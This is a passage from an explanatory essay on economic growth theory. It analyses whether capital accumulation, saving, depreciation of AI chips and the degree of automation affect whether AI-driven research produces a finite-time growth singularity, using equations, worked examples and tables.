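| Singapore, 1970s to 1980s | 8.5% to 6.8% | −1.7 | −3.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

South Korea is the best example of output growth slowing while productivity growth sped up. Its productivity growth rose from 0.1 to 2.4 percent a year, but its capital growth fell from 17.6 to 10.0 percent, which more than offset the gain. In Taiwan, slower labour growth reduced output growth more than slower capital growth did. Singapore's productivity kept falling, though more slowly than before.

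Some of the jump in South Korea's productivity growth is probably just recovery from the recession of 1980, the year that separates the two periods. Young had no data on how fully factories used their machines, so he counted idle capital as if it were working. This makes a slump look like a loss of productivity and a recovery look like a gain.

Economists have also disputed what such accounting can show about causes. Collins, Bosworth and Rodrik (1996) set out the opposing view, that productivity gains induce people to invest, so capital and technology grow together and the accounting credits capital with growth that technology caused. The output equation partly supports this, since better technology makes the extra capital possible in steady growth. But such investment makes capital grow only as fast as output. This could describe Hong Kong, where the investment rate was roughly constant,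 capital grew just 0.7 percentage points a year faster than output, and productivity grew 2.3 percent. It can't explain Singapore, where capital outgrew output by 3 percentage points a year for 24 years.

Others have questioned the productivity figures. After allowing for firms' market power and economies of scale, *Markups, Returns to Scale, and Productivity* estimates that manufacturing productivity in Singapore grew twice as fast as conventional measures suggest. Hahn and Kim (2000), in *Sources of East Asian Growth*, confirm the importance of capital but point out that East Asian productivity growth was high compared with other developing regions, though only moderate by the standards of rich countries. These corrections would reduce the share of the boom attributed to capital. They would have less effect on the explanation of the slowdowns, which depends on how far capital growth fell.

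South Korea also gives an idea of how fast technology must improve before the drag disappears. When labour is growing, the threshold rises by labour's growth rate. For 1980–85 it was about 8.1 percent, still below capital growth of 10.0 percent. At a constant saving rate, productivity growth of 3.7 percent a year instead of 2.4 would have been enough to turn capital from a drag on growth into a boost.

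## Why can capital accumulation not remove an explosion that comes from technology?

In every example so far, output eventually exploded along with technology. Under the output equation, this must happen regardless of the numbers chosen or how much people save. The proof takes only a few lines.

### The proof

Capital shrinks fastest if people stop investing altogether. They cannot invest less than nothing, because a society can't turn its factories back into the food and fuel that went into building them. (A single country could sell its machines abroad, but the world as a whole could not.) So sY is never negative, and the capital equation gives

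dK/dt ≥ −δK

The worst case is therefore a capital stock that only wears out. If it starts at K₀, then at every later date

K ≥ K₀ e^(−δt)

Putting this smallest possible capital stock into the output equation, with labour fixed, gives

Y ≥ A^σ · K₀^α L^(1−α) e^(−αδt)

Everything after A^σ is a positive number at any finite date, though it may be small if the date is far off. So if technology becomes infinite at t*, output does too.

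Diminishing returns strengthen the argument. When α is one third, losing 10 percent of the capital stock reduces output by only about 3.5 percent, for the same reason that adding 10 percent raises it so little.

Trammell and Korinek have already reached this conclusion, noting that if research is automated and its feedback is strong enough, explosive growth follows even if production always requires labour. The published result closest to the proof is a theorem in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, machines take over more and more tasks, and households choose their saving to maximise their lifetime wellbeing. As long as the economy doesn't start with too much capital, its output never falls below what the initial capital stock would have produced with the same degree of automation. Automation raises the return on capital, so households have no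 reason to let the stock shrink.

This minimum is higher than the one above, but it depends on people saving sensibly. The bound with wear holds even if people save foolishly or not at all. It is calculated directly from the capital equation and is not a published theorem.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses the same method on a harder problem. It proves that its model explodes by studying a poorer economy that has no labour. If the poorer economy grows to infinity in finite time, the original, richer one must too.

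### Saving does not change the date

Output can't explode before technology does, either. In the earlier equation for k = K^(1−α), investment adds only a finite amount as long as technology is finite, so capital and output are finite too. Output therefore becomes infinite at exactly t*.

The explosion date, t* = 1/(x g₀), comes from the research equation with computing power fixed. It depends on neither the saving rate nor the stock of factories. A higher saving rate raises k, and therefore output, at every date before t*, but it does not change t*.

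Building capital would delay the singularity if it took AI systems away from research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models what happens when AI workers leave capabilities research for other uses, such as safety or oversight, and the same mathematics applies if they leave to design power stations. Diverting a constant share of them delays the explosion but does not prevent it. In the 40-year example, where λ is 0.75, diverting half the workforce multiplies the wait by 2^0.75, or about 1.7, so the singularity comes after 67 years.

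A diverted share that keeps growing can remove the explosion. At the paper's central estimates, growth becomes merely exponential if the share reaches 47 percent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as capable. The feedback in the 40-year example is stronger, so the shares would have to reach 78 and 99 percent. In both cases the explosion stops because research loses researchers, and it would stop even if those researchers built no capital.

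### What the proof implies before the singularity

No economy will ever produce an infinite amount, so the more useful form of the result concerns finite dates. Relative to their starting values, output and technology satisfy

Y/Y₀ ≥ (A/A₀)^σ e^(−αδt)

This holds whatever path technology takes. If some physical limit stops technology in year 30, the bound for year 30 is still correct.

In the 40-year example, technology is 16 times its initial level after 30 years. If capital depreciates at 5 percent a year, an economy that never invested would have 22 percent of its initial capital left by then. With α at one third, that loss cuts output by 39 percent. If σ is one, output would still be 9.7 times its initial level.

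The table compares this worst case with an economy that only replaces worn-out capital and with the invented economy from earlier, which saves 25 percent of its output. Output in the middle case equals technology.

| Year | Output, no investment | Output, capital kept fixed | Output, saving 25% | Capital, saving 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
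| 30 | 9.7 | 16 | 38 | 13 |
| 36 | 55 | 100 | 412 | 70 |
| 39 | 835 | 1,600 | 14,300 | 718 |
| 40 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Saving greatly increases how much the economy produces. In year 39, the economy that saves is 17 times as rich as the one that never invests. Saving has much less effect on when output reaches a given level, and that effect shrinks as the singularity approaches. Output has risen tenfold after 23.5 years in the economy that saves, 27.4 years with fixed capital and 30.2 years with no investment. It has risen a thousandfold after 37.2, 38.7 and 39.1 years. All three economies reach a millionfold rise within about two months of one another.

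So a lack of capital can delay a tenfold rise in output by several years, even though it cannot delay the singularity. Someone who cares about the next tenfold rise, and doubts that output can actually become infinite, has good reason to care about capital.

The bound is also weak when technology grows slowly at first. In the worst case, wear alone reduces output by 1.7 percent a year, so the bound rises only once technology grows faster than that. In the earlier example with a singularity in year 100, technology initially grows 1 percent a year. Without investment, output would fall to 86 percent of its initial level by year 40 and not recover until about year 68.

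How much output rises also depends on σ, which depends on what A measures. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent more efficient software raises output by 0.1 percent. With capital fixed, the millionfold gain in efficiency at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range then multiplies output by only 4, and the gain at the top by 40. A software explosion that looks almost unlimited could therefore produce a large but quite ordinary rise in output.

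### Capital close to the singularity

Whether capital itself becomes infinite depends on σ and x. As the singularity approaches, technology grows in proportion to (t* − t)^(−1/x), where t* − t is the remaining time. In the 40-year example, x is 0.5, so technology quadruples whenever the remaining time halves.

With capital fixed, output grows in proportion to A^σ, and so to (t* − t)^(−σ/x). Because investment is a share of output, capital can become infinite only if cumulative output before t* is infinite. Cumulative output can stay finite even if output becomes infinite at t*, since very high output might last for too short a time.

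Total output over the 40 years can be finite or infinite, depending on σ. We can divide the 40 years into stages that each use up three quarters of the time left. The first lasts 30 years, the second 7.5, and so on, each a quarter as long as the one before. Technology rises 16-fold from one stage to the next. If σ is one, output also rises 16-fold, so each stage produces four times as much as the last and the total is infinite. If σ is 0.25, output only doubles, so each stage produces half as much as the last and the total is finite, equal to 80 years of output at the initial rate.

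Now let capital grow, and ignore wear, which takes a fixed percentage a year and matters less and less as everything else speeds up. The equation for k becomes

dk/dt = (1 − α) s L^(1−α) A^σ

If σ is below x, the additions to k have a finite sum, so capital is still finite when output becomes infinite. Output grows in proportion to (t* − t)^(−σ/x), just as it would with fixed capital. With σ at 0.25 and the invented economy's saving rate, capital reaches 12.7 times its initial size by the time output becomes infinite.

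If σ is above x, the sum is infinite. Near the singularity k grows in proportion to (t* − t)^(1−σ/x), and raising this to the power 1/(1 − α) gives

K ∝ (t* − t)^(−(σ/x − 1)/(1 − α))

Multiplying A^σ by K^α then gives

Y ∝ (t* − t)^(−(σ/x − α)/(1 − α))

With α = 1/3, σ = 1 and x = 0.5, the exponent is (2 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 2.5, compared with σ/x = 2 when capital stays fixed. Halving the time left multiplies output by 5.7 instead of 4. (When σ exactly equals x, capital still becomes infinite, but extremely slowly.)

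*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, which fits population and stock-market data to curves that reach infinity around 2052, derives exponents of this kind for a more general model. In that model, research can use capital, technology makes labour more productive (σ = 1 − α), and nothing wears out. Removing capital from the research equation gives the same exponents for technology and capital as above. However, the paper covers only solutions in which capital also becomes infinite. The case of finite capital follows from adding up the investment, as in the stages above.

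For technology in the broad sense, capital is normally infinite. Since x equals φ + λ − 1, it is below one whenever φ is below one and λ is at most one, so a σ of one is always above x. Finite capital is a real possibility when A measures something narrow, such as AI software, that adds little to output directly. At Davidson and Houlden's median return, x could be as high as 0.17, which is above the illustrative σ of 0.1.

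Capital also falls behind output near the singularity. If the two stayed proportional, as in steady growth, capital would multiply the exponent by 1.5, giving 3 instead of 2.5. Trammell and Korinek use this proportionality as a shortcut in a related model. It gives the right condition for an explosion there, but it would overstate how steeply output rises. Capital keeps up better when feedback is weaker. At x = 0.05, accumulation raises the exponent from 20 to 29.5, almost the full factor of 1.5.

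The exponent for capital is always one less than the exponent for output, so the ratio of capital to output shrinks in proportion to the time left before the explosion. In the table, the economy that saves starts with capital worth three years of output. By year 39, its capital has grown 718-fold but is worth less than two months of output.

### Where the argument could fail

These figures make the proof look less plausible as a description of a real economy. On the path with no investment, 22 percent of the original capital produces 9.7 times the original output in year 30, so each surviving machine yields about 43 times as much as before. By year 39 it would have to yield nearly 6,000 times as much. The output equation allows this because it assumes that technology raises output without limit even when capital is fixed, which is the assumption most open to doubt.

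It is standard to write output as technology multiplied by a function of all the other inputs. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) does so, following the model of Bloom and colleagues. The proof still holds with a fixed supply of land or minerals if that supply enters the output equation as another factor with its own exponent, because it only multiplies output by a positive constant. Korinek and Suh find that such a fixed factor eventually brings growth to a halt, but in that part of their model the general level of technology stays constant and only automation advances.

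If some input is essential and better methods can't make up for a shortage of it, output could level off even as technology went to infinity. Capital or physical work might be such an input. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones and suppose that AI improves explosively only at the cognitive ones. Because physical tasks are presumably essential, they expect the direct effect on output to be modest.

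They see another way for the explosion to reach output, through better physical technology invented by a superintelligent AI. In their equation, the flow of these inventions rises with some power of cognitive technology. Physical technology then explodes only if that power is at least as large as x, though they conclude that it must explode for any positive power. With a smaller power, the flow of inventions still becomes infinite at the end, but the level of physical technology stays finite, for the same reason that capital can. Suppose x is 0.5, the power is 0.25, and capital and labour are fixed. If inventions at first add 1 percent a year to physical technology, they add 80 percent in total over the 40 years.

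The argument about dates also assumes that research needs no additional capital. The 40-year example holds computing power fixed, so worn-out chips are replaced even on the path with no other investment. If research needed a growing stock of chips or laboratories, t* would depend on saving. A shortage of capital could then delay the explosion, while rapid accumulation could bring it forward or cause one that ideas alone would not. The bound on output would still hold for whatever path technology took, but the research equation alone would not determine that path.

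Finally, the equations assume that *improvements take effect at once*. If every new method reached factories five years late, output would follow the same kind of path five years behind technology, and its singularity would come five years after t*. Delays within research, however, can prevent a singularity altogether. Ord calls the time taken by one pass around the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that a singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If each generation takes at least a month, for example, there is no singularity, however much each one improves on the last.

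Growth can be extremely fast without a singularity. One of Ord's examples eventually outgrows an exponential of an exponential, and any longer chain of exponentials, but stays finite at every date. The bound on output also applies to such paths, provided that A counts only the methods that factories already use.

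## What if research itself needs capital?

The argument that capital cannot remove an explosion assumed fixed computing power, so investment did not affect technology. Real research uses chips, laboratories and electricity, and it uses more of all three every year. Once the research equation includes K^b again, more capital speeds up research, better technology raises output, and part of the extra output becomes new capital.

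Investment therefore affects when technology explodes, and sometimes whether it explodes at all.

### Bringing the date forward

Suppose the 40-year example takes place in the invented economy from earlier, and its research computers are a constant share of the capital stock instead of a fixed quantity. Technology still grows 5 percent a year at first, but the singularity now comes after about 20 years instead of 40. By year 19, technology has risen about 21-fold, compared with 3.6-fold when computing power stays fixed.

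If the same economy starts with half as much capital, research is slower, and technology at first grows 3 percent a year instead of 5. If computing power never grew, the singularity would be 67 years away. But scarce capital is also very productive, so it grows 8.2 percent a year at the start instead of 3.3. The economy makes up most of the shortage, and its singularity comes after about 24 years. Halving the capital stock therefore delays the singularity by about four years if people can rebuild it, and by 27 if they can't.

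Technology would have exploded in this example anyway, because x is 0.5. Capital matters much more when x is below zero, because growth from ideas alone would then slow down.

### The condition for an explosion

To find the condition, hold the number of people constant in both production and research, and let machines do their share of the research through K^b. Aghion and colleagues treat b as the fraction of research tasks that machines have taken over, and α in the same way as the fraction of production tasks. Ignoring wear, the two growth rates are

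g_K = s L^(1−α) A^σ K^(α−1)

g_A = c R^λ K^b A^(φ−1)

Technology raises the growth rate of capital, and capital raises the growth rate of technology. Each also slows its own growth, capital because α is below one and technology because φ is. Capital growth stays constant at the threshold found earlier,

g_K = [σ/(1−α)] g_A

and technology growth stays constant when

g_A = [b/(1−φ)] g_K

So 1 percent more technology supports σ/(1−α) percent more capital, and 1 percent more capital supports b/(1−φ) percent more technology. An extra percent of technology that goes all the way round this loop comes back multiplied by both fractions. The economy explodes if it comes back larger than it started:

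[σ/(1−α)] · [b/(1−φ)] > 1

With φ = −2, b = 1 and σ = 1, ideas get harder to find about as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the United States, machines do all the research, and doubling the machines doubles the flow of ideas. If α is one third, 1 percent more technology supports 1.5 percent more capital, which supports only 0.5 percent more technology, so the feedback fades out. If α is 0.8, the same 1 percent supports 5 percent more capital, which supports 1.67 percent more technology, so the feedback grows. The threshold between these cases is α = 2/3.

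With α at one third, the economy can't sustain accelerating growth from any starting point, because capital growth and technology growth can't both rise at once. Suppose technology is growing 1 percent a year. Capital growth then rises only if it is below 1.5 percent, while technology growth rises only if capital growth is above 3 percent. If capital growth is between 1.5 and 3 percent, both growth rates fall.

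With α at 0.8, capital growth rises as long as it is below 5 percent, so both growth rates rise whenever capital grows between three and five times as fast as technology. An economy outside this range moves into it, and once inside, it cannot leave. If capital is growing too fast, its growth slows while technology speeds up, and if it is growing too slowly, the reverse happens.

It settles where the two growth rates rise at the same percentage rate, with capital growing (σ + 1 − φ)/(b + 1 − α) times as fast as technology. From then on technology follows the same equation as in an explosion driven by ideas alone, with a new feedback strength:

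x_K = [bσ − (1−α)(1−φ)] / (b + 1 − α)

The singularity comes after 1/(x_K g_A) years. Both economies in the table start with technology growing 3 percent a year and capital already growing in step with it.

| Year | Technology, α = 1/3 | Technology growth | Capital growth | Technology, α = 0.8 | Technology growth | Capital growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1 | 3% | 10% |
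| 50 | 2.9 | 1.6% | 3.8% | 8 | 6% | 20% |
| 80 | 4.4 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 125 | 15% | 50% |
| 90 | 5.0 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 1,000 | 30% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1% | 2.6% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The singularity can still be far off when the condition is met. Here x_K is one third, and if technology had initially grown 1 percent a year, the singularity would have been 300 years away.

Aghion and colleagues published the condition with a different proof, which multiplies the two growth rates together. Charles Jones has since marked a step of that proof as wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one, but the condition is unchanged.

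### Why it matters what technology improves

Sandberg reports an earlier textbook condition, which in the notation used here is φ + b > 1. α doesn't appear in it because technology in the textbook model only makes workers more productive. Output is therefore K^α (AL)^(1−α), which is the output equation with σ = 1 − α. The first fraction in the product then equals one, and the condition reduces to b/(1−φ) > 1, or φ + b > 1.

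Sandberg concludes that past innovation and capital can together create explosive growth even when neither could alone. For example, if φ and b are both 0.6, ideas get harder to find and machines have diminishing returns in research, but growth is still explosive because φ + b is 1.2, which exceeds 1.

With φ at −2 and b at 1, however, the sum is −1, and no amount of automation in production changes that. As machines take over more tasks, α rises but σ falls, because the new ideas help only the workers, who matter less and less. The explosion at α = 0.8 therefore depends on technology that improves the machines too. Trammell and Korinek argue that research would take this direction, since there is typically little point in inventing better tools for people once machines can replace them.

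At the opposite extreme, Aghion and colleagues consider an economy where people make all the goods without capital and machines do all the research. With α at zero and both σ and b at one, the product is 1/(1−φ), and the economy explodes if φ is above zero. So a singularity doesn't require automating production, but without it φ would have to be far higher than Bloom and colleagues found.

### How much of production do machines have to do?

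Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu arrive at nearly the same dividing line in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. In their model, every input except technology is something people can buy more of, including AI workers. If doubling all of these inputs multiplies output by 2^d, the economy explodes when

r + d > 1

where r = λ/(1−φ) is the return to research from before. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for r puts the dividing line at d = 0.68.

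The two conditions are the same when σ is one and b equals λ, because the product then becomes r/(1−α), which is above one exactly when r + α is. The worked case gives 0.67 instead of 0.68 because it sets r to one third instead of 0.32. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, research uses part of each year's output, while in Aghion and colleagues' model it uses a share of the capital stock. On the dividing line, output and capital grow at the same rate, so this difference has no effect there.

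When people do most of the work, investment can expand only capital, and d is about a third. If AI systems and robots could do every job, a second identical set of factories and machines would produce as much as the first, and d would be one. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, so land and minerals would lower d only to about 0.95. Full automation would therefore move today's economy from far below the dividing line to far above it.

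The argument assumes that technology multiplies the output of everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu also derive a bound that holds however technology and machines combine, even if more of one is useless without more of the other. Under that bound, an explosion is certain only if r is above one half, so an r of 0.32 doesn't guarantee one.

They also calculate how fast an automated economy could grow without new technology. Using an earlier estimate of how much computation a human brain does, they price the chips needed to match it at about $15,000. If AI software used those chips as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, and each AI worker were as productive as the average American worker, the economy could grow 30 percent a year by investing about a fifth of its output in more machines and AI workers. That growth rate is before subtracting depreciation, and the estimate of the brain's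 computation is very uncertain. This growth is exponential, so it isn't a singularity, but it is ten times as fast as rich countries are used to and comes entirely from accumulating capital.

This explains why Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their review, conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research "may not produce it in isolation". If machines can build machines, growth does not require research. If technology also raises the number of machines that each machine can build in a year, growth accelerates. In their example, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next. Automating research does not guarantee such growth. With α still at a third and φ at −2, technology cannot keep growing even at a constant rate when machines do all the research, because their discoveries lead to too few new machines.

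### Automation that keeps advancing

The condition above treats α and b as fixed, although AI would presumably take over tasks gradually. Korinek and Suh model this with a single index of automation. As the index rises, machines can perform more complex tasks, so they can do a larger share of both production and research. Under their proposition, once the two shares satisfy the condition above, with σ equal to one, technology and output become infinite in finite time.

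Korinek and Suh's proof again compares the real economy with a poorer one. This poorer twin is identical until the day the real economy crosses the threshold, and then stops automating tasks. The real economy can do everything the twin does and has extra options, so it never produces less. The twin's exponents no longer change, so the proof for fixed α and b applies to it, and it explodes. The real economy must therefore explode no later than the twin. The proof assumes a constant saving rate, a constant split of capital between production and research, and no depreciation.

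The next table shows how automation in one part of the economy can make up for a lack of it in the other, with φ at −2.

| Share of production tasks automated | Share of research tasks that machines must exceed |
|---|---|
| 33% | impossible |
| 70% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 15% |

Korinek and Suh stress that with enough automation in production, an explosion follows for any positive share of research and any value of φ. In one of their simulations, where households choose how much to save, the singularity comes shortly after year 10.

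However, the figures in the table depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being one. At that elasticity, a laboratory with a fixed staff and a tenth of its tasks automated could produce unlimited ideas if it had enough computers, which is hard to believe. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below one more natural. The tasks people still do would then limit how much the automated ones can contribute, and a single round of automation would raise the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate.

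Continuing automation can still sustain growth, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If the elasticity is one half, each halving of the tasks left to people makes them four times as effective, because they have twice as much time for each remaining task and half as many tasks slow the research down. If AI takes over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year, effective research grows about 4 percent a year, and if φ is zero, so does technology. That growth is fast, but its rate is steady. A singularity would require automation to accelerate or to take over every task.

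Capital can also become the limit. If α is one third, technology growing 4 percent a year supports capital growth of 6 percent, which is enough to equip the newly automated tasks. But if φ is −2, the same automation lets technology grow only 1.3 percent a year and capital only 2 percent. Effective human research still grows 4 percent, so machines rather than people become the scarce input, and growth fades.

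### Several kinds of research at once

Representing all technology with a single variable, A, hides that some fields improve much faster than others and that fields help one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network of sectors, where advances and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. In their model, technological feedback runs directly from one kind of research to another, while economic feedback runs through output, since a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are stronger than diminishing returns to ideas.

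A one-sector version shows how the two add up. Let AI do all the research, with R = C·A as before, but let computing power grow with the capital stock. One percent more technology then raises research labour by 1 percent directly. It also supports σ/(1−α) percent more capital, which raises research labour by that much again. Keeping technology growing at a constant rate takes 1/r percent more research labour for each percent of technology, so growth explodes if

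1 + σ/(1−α) > 1/r

With fixed computing power, only the 1 remains on the left-hand side, so r must be above 1, as before. When capital accumulation is included, with α = 1/3 and σ = 1, the left-hand side is 2.5 and r only has to be above 0.4. The usual US estimate of r, 0.32, is still too low, but the estimate of about 0.6, which corrects for the declining ability of researchers, is well above the threshold. This case is more favourable to automated research than the one with φ = −2, because it assumes that every improvement in technology also makes the research machines better at research.

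In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all the software research and only 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Even this small share matters because a network with a nearly explosive sector is very sensitive to changes in the other sectors.

To see why, take an invented network of two sectors, software and chips. Suppose the return to software research is 0.9, slightly too low for software to explode by itself. If computing power rises by 1 percent, AI labour rises by 1 percent, which makes software 0.9 percent more efficient, which raises AI labour by another 0.9 percent, and so on. These gains add up to 10 percent more AI labour. If AI does 5 percent of chip research and people do the rest, total effort on chips rises by 0.5 percent. The return to chip research, as estimated earlier,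 is about 5, so chips become 2.5 percent faster. The initial 1 percent gain in computing power has produced a further gain of 2.5 percent, so the network explodes.

The result is sensitive to the return to software. At a return of 0.8, the initial 1 percent produces a further 1.25 percent, but at 0.7 it produces only 0.83 percent, which is too little for a singularity. Automating 5 percent of chip research lowers the return that software needs from 1 to 0.75. The date of the singularity is even more sensitive. Once software and chips are improving in step, and for the same initial growth of software, the wait is 2.7 times as long with a software return of 0.8 as with 0.9, and almost 13 times as long with 0.76. Estimates of the return to software research are far too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

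The example's assumptions favor an explosion. It keeps the return of 5, which counts the workforce as the only input to chip research, and it leaves out the manufacture of new chips. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between people and AI in chip research, so 5 percent automation can have an unlimited effect.

Davidson and colleagues address this last problem and find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That is a substantial condition, given that steady automation with an elasticity of one half produced only steady growth. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast starting from today. The exact number deserves little weight, but the finding that small amounts of automation outside software can tip the balance is likely to hold under better estimates.

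### Explosions that stop when investment stops

When x is below zero and the explosion depends on capital accumulation, neither technology nor capital can become infinite without the other. If capital is finite, technology stays finite because φ is below one, and if technology is finite, capital stays finite because α is below one. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation*, data and capital likewise explode only together.

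Halting capital accumulation can therefore prevent this kind of explosion. In the table with α at 0.8, technology is growing 15 percent a year by year 80, and the singularity is 20 years away. If people then stop adding to the capital stock and only replace what wears out, ideas keep getting harder to find, but research no longer receives additional machines to compensate. Over the next ten years, technology growth falls to 2.7 percent a year instead of rising to 30 percent. The level of technology rises by 77 percent instead of eightfold, and the singularity does not occur.

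## Could low saving or worn-out capital stop the explosion?

Halting investment can also prevent the explosion when x is above zero. In that case, technology explodes even if the capital stock stays constant, but research equipment wears out, and technology can level off if nobody replaces it.

### Wear against feedback

Suppose that machines do the research and need equipment to do it:

dA/dt = c K^b A^(1+x)

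Technology then grows at the rate g_A = c K^b A^x. Each 1% increase in technology raises g_A by x percent, and each 1% loss of capital lowers it by b percent. If people stop investing, capital shrinks at the rate δ, so g_A changes at the percentage rate x g_A − bδ.

If that difference is positive at the start, growth speeds up, which makes the difference larger, so growth keeps accelerating. If it is negative, growth slows down and never recovers. Without any investment, technology therefore explodes exactly when

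x g₀ > b δ

To find the date, put K = K₀ e^(−δt) into the research equation, divide by A^(1+x) and add up the changes, as before:

A = A₀ / [1 − (x g₀/bδ)(1 − e^(−bδt))]^(1/x)

The term 1 − e^(−bδt) rises towards one but never reaches it. The denominator can therefore reach zero only if x g₀/bδ is above one, and it does so at

t* = −ln(1 − bδ/(x g₀)) / (bδ)

In the 40-year example, x is 0.5 and g₀ is 5 percent, so x g₀ is 2.5 percent. If capital wears out at 5 percent a year and b is 0.3, bδ is 1.5 percent, and the singularity moves from year 40 to about year 61. If b is 0.6 instead, bδ is 3 percent, and there is no singularity.

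| Year | Technology, capital replaced | Technology, b = 0.3, no investment | Growth rate | Technology, b = 0.6, no investment | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5.0% | 1 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.1 | 6.5% | 2.6 | 4.4% |
| 40 | infinite | 16 | 11% | 5.7 | 3.6% |
| 60 | no value | 8,300 | 186% | 10.8 | 2.7% |
| 61 | no value | infinite | infinite | 11.1 | 2.7% |
| 100 | no value | no value | no value | 23 | 1.2% |

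With b at 0.6, technology levels off at 36 times its initial level. Output grows much less because factories are also wearing out. With α at one third and σ at one, output peaks at about 4.5 times its initial level after some 85 years and then declines.

Replacing worn-out capital is enough to bring back the singularity in year 40. In the invented economy, where capital is initially worth three years of output, replacement takes 15 percent of output at first. Its cost stays the same while output grows, so the share falls to about 4 percent by year 20 and below 1 percent by year 30.

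Even a lower saving rate leads to a singularity if people maintain it. Wear shrinks along with the capital stock, so any constant saving rate above zero eventually covers it, and capital stops falling. Positive feedback then drives growth to a singularity. If b is 0.6, people save 1 percent of their output, and research keeps a constant share of the capital, the singularity comes after about 59 years. To prevent it, the saving rate would have to fall towards zero and stay there.

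### How fast AI chips wear out

In the 40-year example, research labour is computing power times software efficiency, so b equals λ, which is 0.75. Without investment, a singularity occurs only if computers wear out at less than 3.3 percent a year, which means an average life of more than 30 years.

Investors disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. The large cloud companies spread the cost of theirs over about four to six years. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, thinks two to three years is more realistic. He estimates that using the shorter lives could reduce reported earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to National Law Review. Nvidia replied that the longer lives match what its customers observe. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own estimate.

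Second-hand prices seem to support Burry. According to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2018, had lost 99.4 percent of its launch price by March 2026, and the A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2 percent. But in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, Duprey (2026) cites the head of a firm that tracks rental prices, who said that rents for certain older chips were rising. Burry attributes this to shortages of memory and power, and expects rents to drop when the shortages ease and newer chips arrive (Asianet Newsable, *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*).

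Most of this dispute concerns competition from newer chips. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that a chip can be economically obsolete while still running. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when power is scarce, an old chip can cost more to run than it earns because newer chips do more computing per watt. But if people have stopped investing, there are no newer chips, and owners have good reason to keep the old ones until they fail. The research equation should therefore use the rate at which chips physically fail, which is lower than the rate at which they lose market value.

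In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the popular claim that GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) last "three years at the most" to an anonymous Google employee quoted by an anonymous investor. He contrasts it with a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In Titan's best-cooled section, over 95 percent of the GPUs survived three years, and from just over 60 percent to above 90 percent survived six, depending on how close they were to the cold air. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, run GPUs intensively for five or six years and then use them for lighter work for several more.

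But AI chips run hotter than older hardware, and SpaceDaily cites a Meta study of its Llama model that found an annual chip failure rate of 9 percent. Some of those chips may have been repairable, so the rate of permanent loss could be lower.

The next table shows the 40-year example at four depreciation rates, with b at 0.75 and no investment. In the table, a five-year life means a loss of 20 percent a year, and a three-year life means 33 percent.

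| Basis for the rate | Depreciation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-cooled Titan GPUs, first three years | 1.7% | singularity in year 56 |
| Failure rate in Meta's study | 9% | technology levels off at 2.5 |
| Five-year life | 20% | technology levels off at 1.4 |
| Three-year life | 33% | technology levels off at 1.2 |

An explosion that takes 40 years clearly needs a steady supply of new chips, but a much faster one might not. When b equals λ, the condition simplifies to g₀(1 − 1/r) > δ, where r is the return to research. At Davidson and Houlden's median return of 1.2, software efficiency must initially grow more than six times as fast as chips wear out. Their median guess is that full automation immediately makes progress eight times faster, which easily meets this condition. Even if chips last only three years, the earliest singularity is about nine months away instead of about eight.

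Without that initial jump, software efficiency would still more than triple in the first year, but this is too slow if chips last only three years, and efficiency would level off after rising about 190-fold. Whether worn-out chips can stop a software explosion therefore depends less on the accounting dispute than on how much automation speeds up research at the start.

### Would people stop saving?

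Economists usually model saving with a rule called the Euler equation, which links the growth of a person's consumption to the interest rate:

g_c = (i − ρ)/η

Here g_c is consumption growth, i is the interest rate and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount future wellbeing. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is one, someone with twice as much to spend values another dollar half as much. With an interest rate of 5 percent, impatience of 1 percent and η of 2, people plan for their consumption to grow 2 percent a year.

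A higher interest rate makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets people reach the same future income with less saving, so the saving rate can rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek show that the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to stop superexponential growth as long as η is bounded. They consider an economy where machines can do all the work and each machine can build A machines a year. Anyone who reinvests then earns an interest rate of A, and if technology improves steadily, that rate grows exponentially.

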